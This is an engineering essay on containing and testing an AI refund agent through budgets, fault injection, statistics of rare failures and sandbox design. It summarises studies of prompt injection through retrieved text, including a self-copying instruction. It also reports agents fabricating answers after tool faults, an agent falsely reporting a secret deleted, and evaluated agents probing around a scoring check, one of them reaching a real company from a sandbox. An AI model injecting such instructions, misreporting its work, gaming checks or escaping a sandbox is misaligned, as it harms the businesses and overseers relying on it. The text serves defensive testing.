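The shop can reduce the problem by giving each customer a small limit within the shared one. The orchestrator should check the customer's limit first, so that a refused request uses nothing from the shared bucket. If each customer can get one refund per day, the attacker would need 30 new accounts every hour. The shop can also reserve some permits for its staff. These measures don't remove the conflict entirely, because somebody can still use up a total that limits the loss from all customers together.

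When an agent that issues refunds reaches its limit, the result is usually a delay, and a late refund is better than an emptied account. But for an agent that blocks intruders or orders hospital supplies, a refusal may do more harm than an excessive action. Such an agent might warn a person well before it reaches its limit and have a higher limit for emergencies that applies only with a person's approval.

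### Work that stops halfway

A limit can also interrupt a task between two actions that belong together. The refund agent might pay a customer and then reach its limit before sending the email. An agent moving records between databases might leave half of them in each.

Bhardwaj and colleagues reserve part of a run's time limit for a handover, in which the agent records what it has done and what remains. With a ten-minute limit and a one-minute reserve, the agent works for nine minutes, then spends up to one minute on the handover. They rejected the simpler idea of granting an extra minute at the end, because the real limit would then be longer than the one the owner had approved. There is no handover after an emergency stop, because the owner wants the agent to do nothing more.

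A handover note doesn't fix a half-finished job. When several actions have to happen together, the orchestrator can set aside enough budget for all of them before it allows the first. It can also reserve some budget for reversing them. Both measures leave less budget for other work.

Tighter limits also stop some tasks that would have succeeded. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes the central difficulty as finding the tightest containment in which an agent can still do its job. Muruaga's full set of checks reduced the share of tasks completed by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 when a simulated person could approve some of the blocked actions. Budgets were only one of those checks, so their share of the reduction is unknown.

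### Harm below the threshold

Rate limits and daily budgets give little protection against a slow loss. Over a year, the shop's bucket would allow more than 262,000 refunds, more than the 10,000 orders the shop has on file, and the daily budget of $5,000 would allow $1.8 million.

An attacker who obtains one false $60 refund a day would cost the shop $21,900 a year. The shop's normal refunds come to about $1.1 million a year, so the false ones would add only 2%. Any limit on rates or totals strict enough to catch this would also block a large number of honest customers.

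The shop has to look at something other than volume. It can compare refunds with the goods that customers send back, look for customers who make repeated claims over many months, or examine a random sample of refunds. If a reviewer checks one refund in 20, there is a 79% chance that they will examine at least one false refund within 30 days, though they may not recognise it as false. By then the shop has lost $1,800.

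## How amplification is tested

Knight Capital's position limit was not connected to its orders, and the time limits in *Bounded Loops* had no effect until somebody checked them. The shop's limits could also be failing without the shop knowing. It needs to test how the refund agent behaves when something small goes wrong, and whether the limits would stop it.

### A test of the refund agent

The shop can run the test in a sandbox, a closed copy of its systems where refunds move no real money and emails reach nobody. The test has five steps:

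1. Choose the tasks, such as 30 past refund requests, and write down the authorised effect of each one before any run. For order 4127, that is one refund of $60 and one email.
2. Run every task several times with nothing changed. These runs are the baseline.
3. Make one small change and run the tasks again, with the same model version, instructions and starting data.
4. Record every effect where it lands, in the sandbox's copies of the payment company, the order file and the mail server.
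5. Compare the effects with the baseline and with the authorised effect.

| Small change | How to make it | What a large effect would look like |
|---|---|---|
| An empty field | The lookup returns a record with no order number | Refunds for orders that nobody mentioned |
| A failing tool | The refund tool reports a timeout after the money has gone | Several refunds for one order |
| A status that never completes | The payment company answers "pending" to every check | Hundreds of status checks |
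| An ambiguous request | A customer with three orders writes "refund my order" | Refunds for all three |

The agent's own summary is poor evidence of what it did. In Shapira and colleagues' experiment, the mailbox agent reported that a secret was gone when its owner could still read it. The shop should also keep counting the agent's effects after the run ends, because a rented server, like those in the DN42 case, continues to cost money and a bulk refund may wait in a queue for an hour.

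Making one change at a time shows which change caused an effect, but it misses effects that need several causes together. The endless status checks in *OverServe*, for example, happened only when three causes were present. Testing pairs of changes takes many more runs. Ten possible changes make 45 pairs, so running each pair 300 times would take 13,500 runs. Testing only the pairs in which both changes affect the same tool would take fewer.

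### Why rare effects need many runs

Suppose the agent refunds the whole order file once in every 1,000 runs and otherwise works correctly. Its average amplification factor is

(999 × 1 + 1 × 10,000) / 1,000 ≈ 11

although the median and the 99th percentile are both 1. A test of 300 runs has a 74% chance of missing the failure, and would then report an average of exactly 1. If the failure turns up once, the average is about 34. A test of this length can't produce an average near 11. The shop should therefore report the median, the high percentiles, the largest effect and the share of runs that exceeded the authorised effect, as well as the mean.

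A test with no failures still leaves room for some. If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean test leaves plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 300 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. The shop makes 50 refunds a day, so a 1% failure rate would mean one failure every two days on average. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, the shop would need about 30,000 clean runs. At an illustrative 5 cents a run, testing each small change would cost $1,500, and the shop would have to pay that again for each new version of the model.

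Repeating a test case many times doesn't show how a system handles other cases. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) reports that a system that carries out agents' tool calls succeeded in all 1,000 fault-free runs, but cautions that those runs reused only six cases. If each case either always works or always fails, six successes leave it plausible that as many as 39% of all cases would fail.

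The shop can study rare failures with fewer runs if it splits their probability in two:

P(large effect) = P(fault) × P(large effect, given the fault)

Suppose one lookup in 1,000 returns a blank order number, and the agent mishandles one in ten of those. The large effect then follows one lookup in 10,000, and testers would need about 30,000 ordinary runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If they deliberately start every run with a blank order number, 300 runs should produce about 30 failures. This technique, called fault injection, measures only how often the agent mishandles blank numbers. How often lookups return them has to come from the shop's own records.

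### Testing the limits without the model

If no test run refunds more than $150, either the cap stopped the agent or the agent never attempted a larger refund. To test the cap, the shop can replace the model with a short script that always requests a refund above the limit. The script is cheap to run, and because it behaves the same way each time, the test needs only a few repetitions.

The tests also need checking. A programmer can delete the line that compares each refund with $150, then run all the tests again. If they all still pass, none of them was testing the cap. The same exercise would have shown immediately that the time limits in *Bounded Loops* weren't enforced, because the programmer would have found no enforcement code to delete.

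Shared budgets need harder tests. For each one below, the script knows the right answer in advance.

| Test | What the script does | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous calls | With $100 left, sends ten refunds of $100 at the same moment | One refund goes through |
| Sub-agents | With a $5,000 daily budget, starts ten sub-agents that each attempt ten refunds of $100 | The total stops at $5,000 |
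| Splitting | After the cap blocks a $600 refund, sends ten of $60 for the same order | The order's recorded price still limits the total |
| Restart | Spends $4,000, then crashes and restarts the orchestrator | $1,000 remains |

A faulty orchestrator can pass the test of simultaneous calls by luck, because the gap between reading the balance and subtracting from it may last less than a thousandth of a second. If a programmer adds a one-second pause after the reading in the test copy, a faulty orchestrator will approve several refunds nearly every time, while a correct orchestrator will still approve only one refund.

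The shop should also test the stopping time, because the maximum loss under a rate limit depends on it. It can start a misbehaving script in the sandbox at eight in the evening, without warning the staff, and measure the time until the last refund. That includes the time staff take to notice and respond, which the shop would miss if it pressed the stop button at noon with everybody watching.

The shop should also run the real agent with and without the limits. The runs without limits show how much the shop depends on them. When the limits are on, the shop can see how the agent responds to a refusal, for example by stopping to ask or by splitting the refund into smaller ones.

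### What counting duplicates would have missed

Xu's main experiment shows why it helps to remove safeguards separately. The full system gives every action a fixed key so that the receiving service can recognise and ignore repeated requests. It also records each action before sending it, and after a crash it checks with the receiving service whether the action happened. Xu crashed the system at chosen moments and sent some requests twice, while the receiving service kept its own record of effects.

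In 200 comparisons, the full system never repeated an action, while each of three simpler versions did so 117 times. Xu then switched off only the check that runs after a crash. The system still repeated nothing, but in all 100 of the relevant crash tests it could not determine whether the action had happened. For the refund agent, this would mean 100 customers who might or might not have received their refunds. A tester who counted only duplicates would have concluded that the check made no difference.

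The simpler versions sometimes avoided duplicates only because of how the task worked. In a later test with lost or delayed replies, they duplicated every new alert and every ticket update, but never a step that moved a case to its next stage, because the receiving service accepted that step only from the previous stage and rejected the second request. The payment company's rule against refunding an order twice would protect the shop in the same way. If the sandbox's copy of the payment company lacks that rule, the test will show duplicates that could not happen in reality, and if only the copy has it, the test will miss duplicates that could.

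The full system was more reliable but slower, carrying out about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest version. When Xu made the full system's record-keeping fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved, because the system marks an action as complete only when it has a record of it.

Xu's preprint has a single author and has not been peer reviewed. The experiment replayed 96 recorded model responses instead of running a model each time. Replaying them makes the comparison between safeguards fair, because every version received the same requests, but it can't show what a model would do after seeing an error.

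### NVIDIA and Lakera: scoring an attack at each stage

When an agent works in several stages, testing only the final result can't show where an effect grew or faded. Ghosh and colleagues measured effects at different stages of NVIDIA's AI-Q Research Assistant, which searches documents and the web, summarises what it finds, revises the summary after further searches, and formats the final report. The steps always run in the same order, and each loop repeats a set number of times.

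An attacker might plant an instruction in a document and wait for the assistant to retrieve it. If a tester did the same and the attack failed, the tester wouldn't know whether the search had missed the document or a later stage had ignored the instruction. Ghosh and colleagues avoided this by inserting the attack straight into the search results. They call the point of entry an injection probe. At the end of each stage, an evaluation probe scored the output from 0 (the attack had no effect) to 1 (it fully succeeded).

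The test covered 22 scenarios. In eight, the user was the attacker and asked, for example, about making methamphetamine. In the other 14, the attack was in retrieved text, for example an instruction to put a phishing link in the report. Every scenario had 21 attacks, and each ran five times, for a total of 2,310 runs and 6,930 scores. The table gives the average scores.

| Source of the attack | After the first summary | In the final report |
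|---|---|---|
| The user | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Retrieved text | 0.38 | 0.17 |

The risk score for attacks in retrieved text fell by more than half, from 0.38 to about 0.17, over the assistant's two later stages. Ghosh and colleagues report that these stages reduced the risk by 68% and 65%, but reductions of that size would have left a score of about 0.04. The scores fit if the first of these stages left 68% of the risk in place and the second left 65%, since 0.38 × 0.68 × 0.65 is about 0.17. The two stages therefore gave much weaker protection than the reported percentages suggest.

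The study describes attacks from the user as amplified, although their score rose by only 0.02. A language model assigned many of the scores, choosing between 0, 0.5 and 1. On 99 sampled outputs, it agreed exactly with human reviewers 76.8% of the time, and its average score was 0.27 compared with their 0.30. It is safer to conclude that the later stages did not weaken these attacks.

At least one attack succeeded in 19 of the 22 scenarios, which the averages also don't show. In one of the other three, the attack was an instruction to copy itself from stage to stage, like those in the worm experiments. It failed in all 105 runs, but its true success rate could plausibly be almost 3%, or higher if the 21 wordings tested were similar to each other.

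Ghosh and colleagues then told the final stage not to include links or phrases unrelated to the topic. In the four scenarios they retested, the average score fell by about half, but each scenario still had at least one attack that scored 1. They did not measure whether the new instruction made ordinary reports worse. A separate experiment tested similar instructions, combined with a small model that screens text, on 2,200 harmful requests from users. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 24.0% to 3.7%, so about 80 still succeeded.

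The published data consist of 10,796 traces, each a full record of one run's inputs, outputs and intermediate steps. Other researchers can use them to follow an attack through the system without paying for new runs. Only 400 of the runs are harmless, so the data are much less useful as a baseline for normal behavior.

The assistant's tools could only search, so no attack could delete a record or send a payment. Its fixed number of loops also prevented it from running indefinitely. Ghosh and colleagues tested only deliberate misuse, not accidental faults such as a null value. Their scores measure how completely an attack succeeded. They can't be converted into an amplification factor because a score of 1 could stand for either a harmless phrase or a dangerous link.

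Their method would still work for the refund agent, with dollars in place of scores. The shop could put a false instruction in a delivery note, then record the amount in the model's tool call, the amount the orchestrator approved and the amount the payment company sent. If the tool call was for $600,000 and the payment company sent $60, the shop would know the agent had failed and the limit had worked.

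### Obvious failures and believable wrong answers

Most fault-injection studies of agents measure whether the agent finishes its task, not how much else it changes. They are still useful for deciding which faults to inject.

Faults that look like ordinary data are especially dangerous. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) compares visible errors with replies that arrive normally but contain damaged data. When a visible error persisted and the agent retried the call three or more times, it reported the problem in 82.2% of runs and made up an answer in 7.0%. When it retried at most once, it made up an answer in 20.7%. Damaged data gave the agent no reason to retry. In 554 of the 609 runs with damaged data, it retried at most once, and it made up an answer in 27.8% of those runs.

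A breaker that counts retries would therefore catch the noisy faults but miss many of the quiet ones. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) found a similar divide with a tool that records an agent's run and replays it with one reply changed. Adding retries to their weakest agent raised its success rate after timeouts from as little as 30% to 100%. With out-of-date data, the agent succeeded in only three or four cases out of ten, whatever they tried.

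A tool can also report success when nothing happened. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) blocked a change to an airline booking but let the tool report that it had worked. An agent could discover the truth by reading the booking again. Across all the faults tested, 44 runs relied on the false information and also received evidence against it. The evidence arrived before the agent first used the information in 17 of these runs, and afterwards in 27. The refund agent, for example, might email a customer that the money is on its way, then check the account and find that it isn't. Someone reading a log of only the final state could not tell whether the agent saw the evidence after sending the email or saw it first and ignored it.

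The opposite fault, an action that succeeds but reports an error, leads to double refunds. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) tests a tool wrapper that checks whether an action has already happened before retrying it. In its 300 runs, the comparison agent had instructions to retry without checking, whereas an ordinary agent might sometimes check without being told. Each combination of task, fault level and method had only 25 runs, so even with no failures, a true failure rate of 11% would be plausible.

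Testers also need a realistic mixture of faults. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) based the mixture in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* on 57,240 discussions from 1,774 open-source tool projects. They ran 25 tasks on two models and three agent frameworks. Faults lowered the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and the larger model was no more robust than the smaller one. Both were open models that ran on consumer computers, so the result may not apply to the strongest current models.

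Iannillo and colleagues' mixture of faults reflects what people report, and 91% of its faults were permanent. Users have more reason to report a tool that never works than one that fails once and recovers. Iannillo and colleagues say the mixture does not give the rate at which tools fail in use, so the shop can't use it for the first probability in its calculation.

In 55 of the 450 runs with faults switched on, no fault occurred, in some cases because the agent never called a tool. Excluding those runs, the average score fell by 67% instead of 60%. A shop that injects a timeout into its refund tool should check that the agent called the tool. Otherwise, it may count a run in which no timeout occurred as a success.

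Average call counts can hide a runaway, even in a study of faults. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) found that a fault led to an average of 1.2 extra tool calls for a simple agent and 1.8 for one that also reflects on its failures. But an agent that makes one extra call after each of 999 faults and 500 after the next would average only about 1.5. Gupta ran each setting twice, far too few times to find such a rare runaway.

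Programmers can find some missing limits without running the agent. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes a scanner that searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops with no effective end, and reported 74 potential cases. One was a retry loop with no maximum count, time limit or token budget. Scanning is much faster than running thousands of tests, but a scanner can find only the patterns its programmers specified, so the 74 cases may be a small part of the total. It also can't show that a limit is too high.

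### Three sets of requirements

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, published its *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* in May 2025. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before somebody else does. According to the guide, the results can help an organisation check that it has kept an agent's blast radius small. OWASP's AISVS includes a requirement to test runaway loops and partial failures, where some steps of a task succeed and others don't. In the European Union, rules known as RTS 6 legally require trading firms to test their algorithms.

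| | Cloud Security Alliance | AISVS | RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | Use a compromised agent's credentials to reach other systems | Cause a runaway loop or a partial failure | Double the highest load of the past six months |
| What a good result shows | The agent cannot reach far beyond its task | The limits end the run and leave the data in order | Systems and controls still work when busy |
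| Legal duty | No | No | Yes, every year |

*Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (CSA)* summarises the guide's blast-radius test as a measure of what an agent could do, regardless of what it normally does. At PocketOS, a tester with the agent's file access could have found the token for web domains and tried it on a disposable disk. That one attempt would have revealed the danger without thousands of agent runs. The test doesn't measure how likely an agent is to use the token. The guide has a separate category for exhausting computing resources and service quotas, and suggests measuring how long it takes to contain a problem.

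AISVS comes closest to the tests in this section. OWASP also provides a wiki for the standard that lists audit steps and evidence to collect. For example, an auditor could ask the shop for the result of its restart test. But a runaway can end after 40 calls or after 4,000, so the shop still has to decide how large an effect it can accept.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, requires a trading firm to run two stress tests as part of its annual review. One uses twice the highest number of messages the firm sent and received in the previous six months, and the other uses twice its highest trading volume in that period. The tests cover the firm's controls as well as its algorithms, and must not affect live trading.

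Doubling the load can reveal a control that works under light load but falls behind as requests increase. For instance, if the orchestrator takes a second to update its count, more refunds will get past the control when more requests arrive. But doubling is small compared with the increase in a runaway like Knight Capital's.

The six-month window can also be too short for a business with a busy season. A shop that tests in early July would use a load of twice its peak from January to June, which may still be lower than in an ordinary December. It should base the test on its highest recorded peak, then keep raising the load until something fails, to find its limit.

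Firms must also have a method for testing an algorithm before they deploy or substantially update it, according to the FCA's copy of the rules. This requirement is harder to apply to an agent because the shop controls its own code but not the model. The supplier may replace the model with a newer version, and old test results may not hold for it. The shop can ask for a fixed version where the supplier offers one, and repeat the tests before moving to the next.

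### What a sandbox can miss

A sandbox contains only what its builders thought to copy. A real payment company may slow down when it receives thousands of requests, and real customers reply to emails. If 10,000 people receive an unexpected refund, hundreds may write to ask why, and each message starts another run of the agent. A test won't show these extra runs if its simulated mail server accepts every email without generating replies.

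Delays are easy to leave out too. A simulated cloud service might report its charges immediately, while the real one reports them a day later. A breaker that trips based on the bill would work in the test but fail in use. Each copied service should have the same delays, limits and error messages as the original, as far as the shop can determine them.

An agent may also behave differently because it is in a test. In the Hugging Face incident, hundreds of agents looked for ways around a scoring check that they wrongly believed existed. They had a reason to do this only because they were being evaluated. A refund agent that concludes its customers are imaginary might be more or less careful with their money, and the shop would have trouble telling which from the results.

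Sandboxes can also fail to contain the agent. The Hugging Face attack began in a test of hacking abilities and reached a real company. Those agents had instructions to attack something, so a test of refunds is much less likely to end in a break-in, but an ordinary setup mistake can still do real damage. If the sandbox holds the shop's real payment credential, one wrong address in a settings file can turn a simulated $600,000 refund into a real one. The sandbox should hold only a credential that the real payment company would reject, and its network should block every outside address by default. Before each round of tests, a script with no model in it should try to contact the real payment company and the real mail server. If either responds, the test should not start.
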